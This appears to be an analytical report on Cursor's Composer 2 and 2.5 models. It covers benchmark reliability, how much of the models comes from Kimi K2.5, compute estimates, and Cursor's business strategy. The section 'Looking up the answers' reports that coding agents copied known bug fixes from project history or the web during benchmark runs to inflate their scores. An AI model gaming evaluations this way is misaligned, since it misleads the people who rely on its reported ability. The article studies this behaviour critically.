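| Anthropic | Terminus 2 | Low | 55.1 |
| Leaderboard, as used by Cursor | Claude Code | High, according to Cursor | 58.0 |
| Anthropic | Terminus 2 | Medium | 61.1 |
| Leaderboard | Terminus 2 | Not stated | 62.9 |
| Anthropic | Terminus 2 | Maximum | 65.4 |

Claude Code is Anthropic's own coding agent, and Terminus 2 is a neutral harness that came with the benchmark. TechInformed reported the leaderboard's Terminus 2 score in an article on the release of Opus 4.6, about six weeks before Composer 2 came out.

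Cursor wrote in a footnote to its launch post that it had used the higher of the leaderboard score and its own result for each rival model, but it limited Anthropic's models to results from Claude Code. With the leaderboard's Terminus 2 score, Opus would have been ahead of Composer 2.

There is a good argument for using Claude Code, because many of Anthropic's customers use it and Cursor also tested its own model in its own harness. But Cursor added instructions to the Terminal-Bench prompts about where to put files and how to set up the environment. The Claude Code runs on the leaderboard presumably didn't include these instructions, which may have given Composer a small advantage.

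GPT-5.4 beat Composer 2 on all three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, it led by about 5 points in Cursor's run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a higher score, measured at the "xhigh" effort setting, which would make the lead 13 points. In Cursor's run, OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks, and Cursor counted them as failures. If GPT-5.4 had solved those five at the same rate as the rest, it would have scored about 70.5. Solving all five would have raised its score to 72.1, so the refusals explain at most two-thirds of the difference between GPT-5.4's two scores. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable for a buyer, who gets no work from them, but it makes the score a worse measure of ability.

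### How much of this is chance?

A score on 89 tasks is a rough estimate of how a model would do on similar tasks in general. With a success rate p and n tasks, each tried once, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.617 × 0.383/89) ≈ 0.052,

or about 5 points. Cursor ran each task five times, but this helps less than one might expect, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. If ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task and k is the number of attempts, the formula becomes

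√(p(1 − p)/n × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)).

*Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings*, a statistical analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates ρ at between 0.5 and 0.8, which gives Composer 2 a standard error of 4 to 4.7 points. The leaderboard's margin for Opus with Terminus 2 is only 2.7 points, about what one would expect if it covered the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks but not the choice of tasks.

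When two models are tested on the same tasks, their scores share some random error, so the error in the gap between them can be smaller than if they had taken separate tests. If their results have a correlation of, say, 0.5 across tasks, the gap has about the same standard error as each score. Composer 2's lead of 3.7 points over Opus in Claude Code would then be less than one standard error. The LessWrong analysis found that 24 of 25 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate statistically.

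SWE-bench Multilingual has more tasks (300), so its standard error is about 2.5 points. In Cursor's runs, Composer 2 trailed Opus by 2.1 points and GPT-5.4 by 3.1, so those gaps are not conclusive either. Cursor reports its CursorBench scores without a task count or a margin of error. If CursorBench also had 300 tasks, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and Composer 2's lead over Opus would be only slightly larger than that.

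The harness can matter more than the model. In the LessWrong analysis, Opus 4.6 scored 8 points higher in one harness than in another, and Opus 4.5's scores varied by 15 points across four harnesses. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that moving an OpenAI model from Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to Terminus 2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points on a corrected version of the benchmark. The gap closed when they gave the agents more time. A time limit should therefore favor a fast model like Composer, although speed is also useful to developers.

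### Faulty tasks

The corrections to Terminal-Bench make the comparison with Opus look worse for Composer 2. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench's developers (2026) released version 2.1, which fixed problems in 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine depended on outside software that had changed since the benchmark came out, and eight didn't allow enough time or computing resources for at least one valid solution. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, one task required a PostgreSQL database query, but its tests checked for a different system's output.

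Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the combination Cursor had used for its comparison, gained the most from these fixes, at 12.1 points. That gain would raise Opus from 58.0 to about 70, so Composer 2 would have had to gain more than 8 points to stay level. Composer 2 might also have gained, since most agents did. Buchanan and colleagues found that the order of 19 agents changed little after the fixes, but Composer 2's lead over Opus was small enough that even a minor reshuffle could reverse it.

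### A private test made by the seller

The CursorBench result is harder to check than the others because outsiders can't inspect the tasks or repeat the test. Cursor wrote the benchmark and ran it. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability* describes CursorBench as an internal quality-control tool that Cursor moved into product marketing.

Composer 2 also had an advantage because Cursor had trained it in the harness used for the test, while the other models were developed elsewhere. Cursor tracked CursorBench scores during training as well. If a company tries many variations of a model and keeps those that do best on one test, the score on that test will tend to overstate the model's ability, even if the model never trains on the test's tasks.

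The pattern of scores fits this concern. Among the four leading models in the table, and using Cursor's preferred scores, Composer 2 comes second on CursorBench, third on Terminal-Bench and last on SWE-bench Multilingual. But the same pattern could appear if Composer 2 really were better at everyday work than at public benchmarks. Someone who plans to use the model in Cursor should care most about its performance in Cursor's harness, including the home advantage.

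There is good evidence that Cursor doesn't simply arrange the results in its own favor. Its launch chart put GPT-5.4 at the top, and SiliconANGLE reported that Composer 2 trailed GPT-5.4's high and medium effort settings. Later versions of CursorBench have been much less flattering to Cursor's own models. In its article, Anthropic calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it offers every major model, but the article is marketing from one of Cursor's suppliers, and Cursor's own models compete with the others.

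The research organization Epoch AI also lists CursorBench scores, but it copies them from Cursor's public leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check.

### Cursor's case against public benchmarks

Cursor argues that public benchmarks have worse problems. SWE-bench consists mostly of isolated bug fixes, and some Terminal-Bench tasks are puzzles, such as computing chess moves. Public benchmarks mainly test whether code works, while developers also care about readability, speed, cost and how the agent behaves. These benchmarks can also give similar scores to models of very different strength. Cursor gives the example of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that scored 73.3 on SWE-bench Verified, close to GPT-5's 74.9.

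Its other main argument is about contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's answers during training. SWE-bench uses public projects whose fixes are online, whereas CursorBench uses private sessions, which Cursor says completely avoids the problem. That is plausible for the answers themselves, as long as Cursor keeps its own code out of training, but a model trained on similar tasks would still have an advantage.

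OpenAI made the strongest case for distrusting the older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, when it stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It had examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these. One problem required a specific function name that wasn't in its description, so many correct solutions failed.

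These faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84 percent, and the best models already scored 80.9 percent. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

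OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro tasks are also broken.

Neither audit covered SWE-bench Multilingual, the version Cursor used for Composer 2. But it also uses real bugs that were already fixed in public projects, so a model's training data may include some of the fixes.

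### Looking up the answers

A model can find a fix during the test instead of remembering it. In a later post on Cursor's blog, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain compared scores in the usual environment with scores in a stricter one. The stricter environment removed the project's history, which can contain the future fix, and blocked nearly all internet access.

| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual, usual | Strict | Drop |
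|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 76.8 | 73.3 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 76.1 | 75.2 | 0.9 |

Composer 2.5 scored higher than both rivals in the usual environment and lower than both in the strict one. Its SWE-bench Pro score fell from 74.7 to 54.0, the largest drop in the study. Some of the lost points may have come from legitimate uses of the internet, but in one run Composer 2.5 found the commit that fixed the bug, read it, and copied it into the project. Jain also reviewed transcripts of Opus 4.8 and found that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63 percent of its successful SWE-bench Pro solutions.

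Jain doesn't report results for Composer 2. If Composer 2 behaved the same way, its score of 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual was too high, and it trailed Opus 4.6 by more than the table shows. The study supports Cursor's preference for private tasks but also makes Composer's scores on public benchmarks less convincing.

### Independent tests

The best outside test of Composer 2 appeared in Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5*, published on 20 May 2026, two months after Composer 2 launched. Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index was then the average of three benchmarks.

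| Benchmark | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA (writing code) | 12% | 47% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64% | 66% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about a codebase) | 69% | 72% |
| Coding Agent Index | 48 | 62 |

Artificial Analysis measured Composer 2 at 64 percent on Terminal-Bench, slightly above Cursor's 61.7 and well within the margin of error, so Cursor seems to have reported the score honestly. Composer 2 scored 12 percent on SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, much lower than any score in Cursor's launch post. Artificial Analysis wrote that Composer 2.5 belonged among the leading coding models, "something that wasn't clear for past releases."

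There seems to be no controlled study of how well developers work with Composer 2 compared with other models. The public evidence from users consists of forum posts and individual usage records, which can reveal bugs and costs but can't show which model is better.

### How good was Composer 2.5?

Composer 2.5 came third in Artificial Analysis's index with 62 points, close behind Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code (66) and GPT-5.5 in Codex (65), both at high effort settings. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came out ahead on CursorBench when all the models used their default settings in Cursor. Like Composer 2, it did relatively better on Cursor's own test.

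Most of Composer 2.5's 14-point improvement over Composer 2 came from SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA. It gained an average of only 2.5 points on the other two benchmarks. Jain's later results raise the possibility that Composer 2.5 looked up some of the fixes, because its score fell most on this benchmark family in the strict environment. Artificial Analysis used its own tasks and setup, so the size of any such effect is unknown. It removed the benchmark from its index in June and added checks for this kind of cheating in August, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

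### Cost per task

Cursor published a chart comparing the median cost of a CursorBench task for Composer 2 and other models. Composer 2 cost about as much as smaller models, or larger ones run at low effort, and scored close to the best. Cursor calculated the costs from list prices because it couldn't measure how much computation its rivals' models used, so the chart shows what customers would pay, not how efficient the models are.

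Artificial Analysis found that the next version, Composer 2.5, cost an average of $0.07 per task on the standard variant and $0.44 on Fast. Opus 4.7 cost $4.10 and GPT-5.5 cost $4.82 at their highest-scoring settings, while comparable agents at medium effort cost between $1.24 and $2.21. Fast cost about six times as much as the standard variant and took 6.7 minutes per task instead of 9.3. In May 2026, price was clearly a better reason to use Composer than its scores.

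### Against the models of late 2026

By November 2026, newer models were both better and cheaper than Composer 2.5. The table shows some of Cursor's published results on CursorBench 4.0, a harder version of the benchmark with longer tasks. Each model appears once for each effort setting.

| Model and effort | Rank of 81 | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 1 | 57.8% | $13.43 |
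| Grok 4.7, extra high | 20 | 46.3% | $6.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, low | 27 | 44.9% | $0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 34 | 42.3% | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 70 | 29.4% | $0.25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 73 | 27.7% | $0.68 |

Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, scored about 15 points higher than Composer 2.5 at less than half the cost. Composer 2 isn't on the list.

Scores from different versions of CursorBench aren't comparable. Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent in March, and Claude Fable 5.2 later got the same score on version 4.1, which has much harder tasks, at $48.11 per task. Gemini 4 Neon had the highest score on that version, 65.4 percent.

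Terminal-Bench has changed in the same way. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4 percent on version 2.1, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. By then, Terminal-Bench's developers had released version 3.0 because the leading models' scores on the old version were too close together. At the release of version 3.0, the best models solved about 34 percent of its tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 74.6 percent on version 2.1 but only 14.6 percent on version 3.0, so a model with Composer 2's abilities would probably have solved very few of the version 3.0 tasks.

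## How much of Composer 2 comes from Kimi K2.5?

Composer 2 took its design and all of its starting weights from Kimi K2.5, but Cursor says only about a quarter of the computation behind the finished model went into the base. Neither fact shows how much of Composer 2's ability came from Kimi. On one public benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well as Composer 2 by Moonshot's figures, but it scored far lower on Cursor's own benchmark.

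### Design and weights

Composer 2 has the same architecture, tokenizer and number of parameters (1.04 trillion) as Kimi K2.5. The only known additions are the multi-token prediction layers.

Moonshot had also borrowed much of the design. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the model's architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's, but with 384 experts per layer instead of 256 and half as many attention heads, which relate each token to earlier ones.

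Cursor's training could change every weight in Kimi K2.5. Someone with both models' weights could measure how much they differ, but Cursor hasn't released Composer 2's weights. The difference would also be a poor measure of how much of Composer 2 comes from Kimi K2.5, because small changes to many weights can greatly alter what a model does.

### What does "a quarter of the compute" mean?

When Lee Robinson confirmed on 20 March that Composer 2 had an open base, he said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from that base and the rest from Cursor's own training, eWeek reported. Moonshot's congratulatory statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, also mentions Cursor's "high-compute RL training". This lends his account some support, because Moonshot has little reason to exaggerate Cursor's part. But Cursor has never published a breakdown of the compute, and the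 *Composer 2 Technical Report* doesn't give one.

It's unclear whether Robinson counted the computation for generating rollouts as well as for updating the weights. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training on the token takes about six, because calculating how to change the weights takes another four. Generating rollouts therefore adds about a third to the computation needed to train on them. If Robinson included rollout generation, leaving it out would raise the base's share from 25 percent to at most 31 percent.

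The choice matters more if he was counting GPU time, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. If rollouts took two-thirds of Cursor's GPU time, which Dzhulgakov described as the conventional share for inference, leaving them out would raise the base's share to 50 percent.

Measuring by GPU time would also increase the base's share because Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on Nvidia's H800 chips, which are much slower than the B300s Cursor used. The same number of operations therefore took Moonshot more hours. Robinson didn't say which unit he meant, or whether he included experiments that Cursor later discarded.

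### An estimate of the total

Moonshot's papers contain enough information for a rough estimate of the base's compute. The usual rule is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The table applies it with 32 billion active parameters. The token counts come from *Kimi K2* and *Kimi K2.5*, but the operation counts are estimates that neither company has published.

| Training stage | Tokens | Estimated operations |
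|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 pretraining | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 pretraining on text and images | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 training on long sequences | 0.7 trillion | 0.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Total for the base | 31.2 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |

This leaves out Moonshot's fine-tuning and RL, for which it gives no totals. If the base was a quarter of the whole, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, for a total of roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵. (Some AI laws set thresholds in training operations, so the total can matter legally too.)

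By the same rule, Cursor's part would equal training on more than 90 trillion tokens, three times as many as Moonshot used. That seems far too many for a project of about five weeks. However, the rule leaves out attention, which takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. Moonshot did nearly all of its pretraining on sequences of 4,096 tokens, where attention adds less than a tenth to the computation. Cursor used sequences of 32,000 tokens and more.

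*Kimi K2* reports that at a sequence length of 128,000 tokens, doubling the number of attention heads would increase the model's computation by 83 percent. The existing heads must therefore account for about 83 percent of the current computation, and each token takes roughly five times as many operations as the rule gives. Cursor could have reached its total with far fewer than 90 trillion tokens.

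The hardware requirement is also believable. Spread over five weeks, 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations come to about 6 × 10¹⁸ per second. Assuming each GPU sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, Cursor would have needed about 6,000 GPUs. Robinson's figure of a quarter is therefore plausible, although the true number of operations could easily be half or twice this estimate.

### Composer 2.5's 85 percent

Cursor gave a higher figure for Composer 2.5, which it built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. On its product page, Cursor attributes 85 percent of the model's compute to "additional training and RL". The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) both call this 85 percent of the compute budget. That is misleading because the other 15 percent was Moonshot's compute and was never in Cursor's budget.

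Cursor's chart splits the 15 percent evenly between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, at 7.5 percent each, according to Build Fast with AI and BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*. The two pretraining runs were nearly the same size, at 15.5 and 15 trillion tokens, so Cursor seems to have counted both and used a rule much like the one above.

If 6 × 10²⁴ operations were 15 percent of Composer 2.5's total, the total was about 4 × 10²⁵. Cursor contributed 3.4 × 10²⁵ of that, nearly twice its contribution to Composer 2. This ratio doesn't depend on the estimate for Kimi, but it holds only if Cursor counted the same way both times. Cursor doesn't say whether the 85 percent includes training it had already done for Composer 2.

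### Scores before and after Cursor's training

Test scores are closer to what most people mean by the question. The technical report gives Kimi K2.5's scores from Cursor's own runs, and Moonshot published scores for two of the three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's run | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's score | Composer 2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 | 25.3 |
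| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 14.4 or 10.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 8.6 or 0.7 |

Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 is largest on CursorBench partly because scores on that benchmark are more spread out. In Cursor's runs, GPT-5.4 had the highest score on all three benchmarks, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest of the outside models. They were 28 points apart on CursorBench but only 12 on SWE-bench Multilingual. As a share of the gap between them, Composer 2's gain is much more even, at 91 percent on CursorBench, 75 percent on Terminal-Bench and 74 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual.

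Cursor also trained Composer 2 with its own tools and on the kinds of requests its customers make. Composer 1's results show how much this can help. In Cursor's runs, Composer 1 trailed Kimi K2.5 on two public tests, by 7 points on Terminal-Bench and 8 on SWE-bench Multilingual. But it scored 38.0 on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, 2 points higher than Kimi.

Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual depends heavily on which Kimi score is used. The lower score gives a gain of 8.6 points, or about 26 more solved problems out of 300, while the higher score gives a gain of 0.7 points, or two problems, which could easily be chance. The technical report says Composer 2 performed similarly to Kimi K2.5 on this test, although its table also contains the lower score.

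Kimi K2.5 scored 7.9 points lower in Cursor's harness than in Moonshot's own result, while GLM-5 lost 6.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 2. Some of Composer 2's gain over Kimi in that harness therefore probably came from learning to work in it rather than from getting better at fixing bugs. That gain is still the relevant one for Cursor customers, but the smaller gain over Moonshot's result is a useful warning that Cursor may have added less programming ability than the larger one suggests. Running Composer 2 in Moonshot's setup would separate the two effects, but Cursor doesn't offer the model outside its own products.

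Composer 2.5 is better evidence that Cursor's training added real ability. It started from the same checkpoint as Composer 2, so Kimi can't account for the difference between them. Cursor reports increases from 73.7 to 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, from 61.7 to 69.3 on Terminal-Bench, and from 52.2 to 63.2 on a harder version of CursorBench. The evidence is weaker than these scores suggest, because Artificial Analysis measured a much smaller gain on Terminal-Bench and Composer 2.5 did worse on SWE-bench Multilingual when it couldn't look up fixes.

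### Where the knowledge came from

Before Cursor trained it, Kimi K2.5 correctly answered 83.2 percent of the questions on FreshBench, Cursor's test of programming knowledge. Cursor hasn't published Composer 2's score, but it can be at most 16.8 points higher.

Kimi must account for an even larger share of Composer 2's general knowledge. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on web text, code, mathematics and reference material, while Cursor's data was mostly code. Kimi K2.5 scored 87.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. Composer 2's command of ordinary English, which it needs to understand a short bug report, almost certainly comes from Kimi. Cursor's training may also have erased some knowledge unrelated to programming, but Cursor published no tests that would show this.

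### Why a share of compute isn't a share of credit

The 85 percent figure doesn't show how much Cursor's own work contributed to Composer 2.5's performance, because compute measures the amount of arithmetic done, not its effect. Build Fast with AI nevertheless infers from the figure that Cursor's work accounts for the "vast majority" of that performance, and BestHub draws much the same conclusion.

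*Kimi K2* reports an experiment in which an early version of the model learned more from better-prepared data, with about the same amount of training. When Moonshot trained it on a set of encyclopedia text ten times, it answered 23.8 percent of questions correctly on a factual test. When Moonshot instead had a model rewrite the text in ten different ways and trained on each version once, the score was 28.9 percent.

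Efficiency can make a contribution look smaller when it is measured by compute. In small-scale tests, Moonshot found that activating one expert in eight took 1.69 times as much compute to reach the same loss as activating one in 48. If Moonshot had used the less efficient design and needed 1.69 times the compute to reach the same quality, its share of Composer 2's compute would have risen from 25 percent to 36 percent, though it would have given Cursor nothing more.

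Cursor's training also depended on Moonshot's. A model with random weights would fail every coding task, so RL would have nothing to learn from. The two contributions worked more like multiplication than addition, so there is no natural way to split credit for the result between the two companies.

The compute figures capture little of Kimi K2.5's value to Cursor. If Robinson was right, Cursor used three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base, so repeating Moonshot's pretraining would have increased Cursor's compute by only about a third. But Cursor would also have needed trillions of tokens of carefully prepared text, a tested design and several more months.

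### Is it Moonshot's model or Cursor's?

Composer 2's 25-point gain on the benchmark closest to the product's actual use makes Fynn's description of it as "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" hard to defend. Moonshot's naming also supports treating Composer 2 as a new model. Hardly anyone calls Kimi K2.5 "just K2", although it got about half of its pretraining from Kimi K2. By Cursor's figures, that is a larger share than Composer 2 got from Kimi K2.5.

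Moonshot owned both of those models, though, so nobody had reason to ask whose work K2.5 was. Cursor presented Composer 2 as its own achievement while relying on another company's work. Cursor's best argument is that it could have replaced Kimi, since it also considered GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 and might have reached a similar result with either. Kimi would then matter less to Cursor's success, but Cursor would still have depended on another company's pretraining.

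The fairest short description of Composer 2 is "a new model derived from Kimi K2.5". Cursor deserves most of the credit for how well the model works as an agent in its editor, while Moonshot supplied most of the knowledge that made the training possible.

Moonshot also influenced how Cursor trained its models. For Composer 2.5's continued pretraining, Cursor used Muon, a method of updating weights that Moonshot had adapted for training Kimi K2. In the same announcement, Cursor said that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's total, the new model would take about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, with none coming from Moonshot's training. Grok 4.5, the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor, came out in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with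 Cursor's help*).

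## Why does Cursor build its own models?

Cursor builds its own models mainly because reselling other companies' models had become a bad business. Its suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also sold coding agents to the same developers at flat monthly prices that Cursor couldn't match while paying for every token. With Composer, Cursor's costs depended on computing power instead of a rival's prices. Cursor soon ran short of computing power, which led it to SpaceX.

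### A reseller competing with its suppliers

Early on, Cursor charged customers a monthly fee, sent their requests to models such as Claude or GPT, paid the suppliers for the tokens, and kept the difference. This worked well as long as the suppliers didn't make coding tools themselves.

Claude Code passed Cursor in annualized revenue in late 2025 and reached $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. OpenAI's Codex was at $1 billion in January. Developers also had less need for a special editor, because these agents could do a whole job from the command line. Sacra reports that Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its own model the priority. Composer 1 had come out in October, before the Claude model that Sacra credits for Claude Code's surge, so the emergency sped up a plan Cursor had already started.

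### How the margin disappears

A supplier that sells a flat-rate plan pays only the cost of running the model, while a reseller pays the supplier's list price, which includes the supplier's profit. Suppose both sell a $200 monthly plan, the reseller gets no discount, and running the model costs the supplier 30 percent of the list price, a figure invented for this example. The table shows what each earns from one customer.

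| Customer's monthly use, at list price | Supplier earns | Reseller earns |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $170 | $100 |
| $400 | $80 | −$200 |
| $1,000 | −$100 | −$800 |
| $5,000 | −$1,300 | −$4,800 |

The supplier breaks even when a customer uses $667 worth of tokens, while the reseller breaks even at $200. With eight customers like the one in the first row and two like the one in the third, the supplier makes $1,160 a month and the reseller loses $800. A 20 percent volume discount would raise the reseller's break-even point only to $250.

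If the reseller limits how much each customer uses or raises its price, the heaviest users, who are often the most enthusiastic, get more for their money from the supplier. The supplier can also serve heavy users at a loss for a while to win the market, while the reseller still has to pay full price for the same tokens.

Cursor's $200 Ultra plan included $400 worth of other companies' models at list price, so Cursor lost money on any subscriber who used the whole allowance unless its suppliers discounted their prices by at least half.

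According to The Decoder, Cursor estimated that a $200 Claude Code subscription could use about $5,000 of computing a month. That figure is for a very heavy user, not the average subscriber. It may also be too high, because Cursor can only guess at Anthropic's hardware costs. If Cursor used Anthropic's list prices instead, the true cost would be lower, and so would Anthropic's subsidy. Cursor would still be at the same disadvantage, because it had to pay close to those list prices.

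### Revenue without much profit

The Decoder also reported in March that Cursor was losing money on consumer subscriptions and relying on business contracts to support the company. Citing Bloomberg, it said Cursor had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers. Annualized revenue was then more than $2 billion, or roughly $167 a month for each daily user. The basic individual plan cost $20 a month, so much of the revenue must have come from businesses and heavy users.

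Revenue kept growing after that, but estimates differ widely. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) put annualized revenue near $2.6 billion in June, while a company profile by Amplifying, citing Forbes, gives about $4 billion for the same month. *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports that filings show $608 million in revenue since SpaceX completed its purchase on 14 August. If that covers the period to the end of September, as a quarterly filing would, the annual rate was about $4.6 billion, which fits the Forbes figure better. If it runs to the end of November, the rate was about $2 billion.

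None of these figures is profit. A reseller's revenue includes the money it passes on to its suppliers, so its losses can grow even if its sales double.

### What a model of its own changes

Composer 2 could make the $200 Ultra plan cheaper for Cursor to provide. The plan's $400 allowance paid for about 88 of the cached example sessions on Claude Opus 4.6, at $4.55 each. At Cursor's list prices, the same sessions would cost $57 on standard Composer 2, leaving $143 of the subscription, or $136 on Composer 2 Fast, the default, leaving $64. Cursor hasn't published its real costs, but they should be lower than its list prices unless it sells the model at a loss.

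Training is a fixed cost, but probably not a large one for a company of Cursor's size. The rough estimate of 6,000 GPUs for five weeks comes to about 5 million GPU-hours, or $20 million at an assumed $4 an hour. That is less than four days of Cursor's revenue in March. Salaries, failed runs and earlier experiments would add a good deal. But moving an Ultra subscriber from heavy Opus use to standard Composer 2 would save $343 a month at list prices, so about 58,000 subscriber-months would repay the $20 million.

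Cursor still has to buy Claude for customers who won't accept its own model as a replacement. This is a good reason for Cursor to have made its model the default wherever it could and to have given it a more generous allowance.

### Is a specialized model a good bet?

Sanger said that Composer 2 couldn't do taxes and added, "It won't be able to write poems." According to The Decoder, he argued that training only on code allowed for a smaller and cheaper model. But Composer 2 is the same size as Kimi K2.5, a general model, so any saving has to come from getting more coding ability out of a model of that size.

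The advantage of training inside its own harness is easier to defend, because Anthropic and OpenAI have to serve many products. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* argues that this settles the common debate over whether the model or the harness matters more, because Cursor can fit each to the other. It also concedes that specialized coding models have become rarer as general ones from Anthropic and OpenAI took the market.

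Cursor also has data that a company without an editor would struggle to collect, such as the customer reactions it uses in real-time RL. In April, PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) listed Cursor's model, its cycle of user data and its distribution as the things SpaceX was paying for. But Anthropic and OpenAI get similar data from Claude Code and Codex, so Cursor's advantage shrinks as those products grow.

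The main risk is that general models improve so quickly that a specialized model loses its lead before it has paid for itself. Composer 2.5 was a bargain for about six months. By November, Claude Haiku 5.5 beat it on Cursor's own benchmark at less than half the cost per task. Cursor would have to keep training new models just to keep up.

Building on Kimi K2.5 also traded dependence on Anthropic for a milder dependence on Moonshot. Anthropic can raise its prices or end a contract, which would affect Cursor immediately. Moonshot can't take back weights that Cursor has already downloaded, but it decides whether its next model will be open and on what terms, and it made those terms stricter with Kimi K3. A company that can't pretrain a large model itself eventually has to accept another developer's terms or keep using an aging base model.

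Cursor moved away from narrow specialization less than four months after Sanger had presented it as a strength. *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, Cursor's July announcement of a model trained with SpaceX's AI business, calls Grok 4.5 the first model Cursor had built for more than software engineering. The announcement mentions finance and legal work, and describes a broader training mix than Composer 2.5's, including research papers and science problems. Cursor now had access to much more computing power, so it had less need to choose between coding and other abilities.

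### OpenAI and Astral

On 19 March, the day Composer 2 came out, OpenAI announced that it would acquire Astral. The timing looks like a coincidence. Astral makes uv and Ruff, two widely used tools for the programming language Python. The first installs the packages a project needs and keeps their versions consistent, and the second checks code for errors and formats it.

A coding agent working in Python uses tools like these constantly. It has to install a project's packages before it can run the tests, and an automatic checker gives it quick feedback on its edits. OpenAI could therefore use Astral's engineers to make Codex faster and more reliable, and could also gain influence over tools that developers already had installed.

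Both tools are open source under permissive licenses, so anyone, including Cursor, can keep using, changing and redistributing the versions already released. OpenAI would decide the direction of later versions and how much time its engineers spent on them. Cursor was in much the same position with Kimi K2.5.

OpenAI and Cursor were moving toward each other's business when they made the two announcements. OpenAI was buying developer tools, and Cursor was training a model. By the time Grok 4.6 came out, the technology site tbreak was describing the market as three companies that each owned both a model and a coding product.

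### Composer 2.5 and the shortage of computing power

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. The improvement came from more training and harder tasks. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, because Composer had begun to solve most of its training problems and had little left to learn from them. Cursor also selected harder tasks and created new ones as training went on.

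Continuing this way took relatively few resources because Cursor kept its base model and much of its training system. But on 21 April, about a month before the release, Cursor had written that it wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". In the same post, it announced a partnership that would let it train on Colossus, the data center complex of xAI, the AI company that had become part of SpaceX.

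### From partnership to purchase

Under the partnership, SpaceX could buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the work the two companies did together, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). Cursor had been about to raise $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Futurum's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* (2026) reports that Cursor was hours from closing that round, led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

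The option was better for Cursor than the funding round, even if SpaceX never used it. The $10 billion was five times what Cursor had planned to raise, and the partnership gave it access to computers that would have been hard to rent. SpaceX got time to see whether the collaboration worked. PitchBook described the $10 billion as a hedge and thought the purchase depended on whether Cursor could use the hardware to train a coding model as good as its rivals'.

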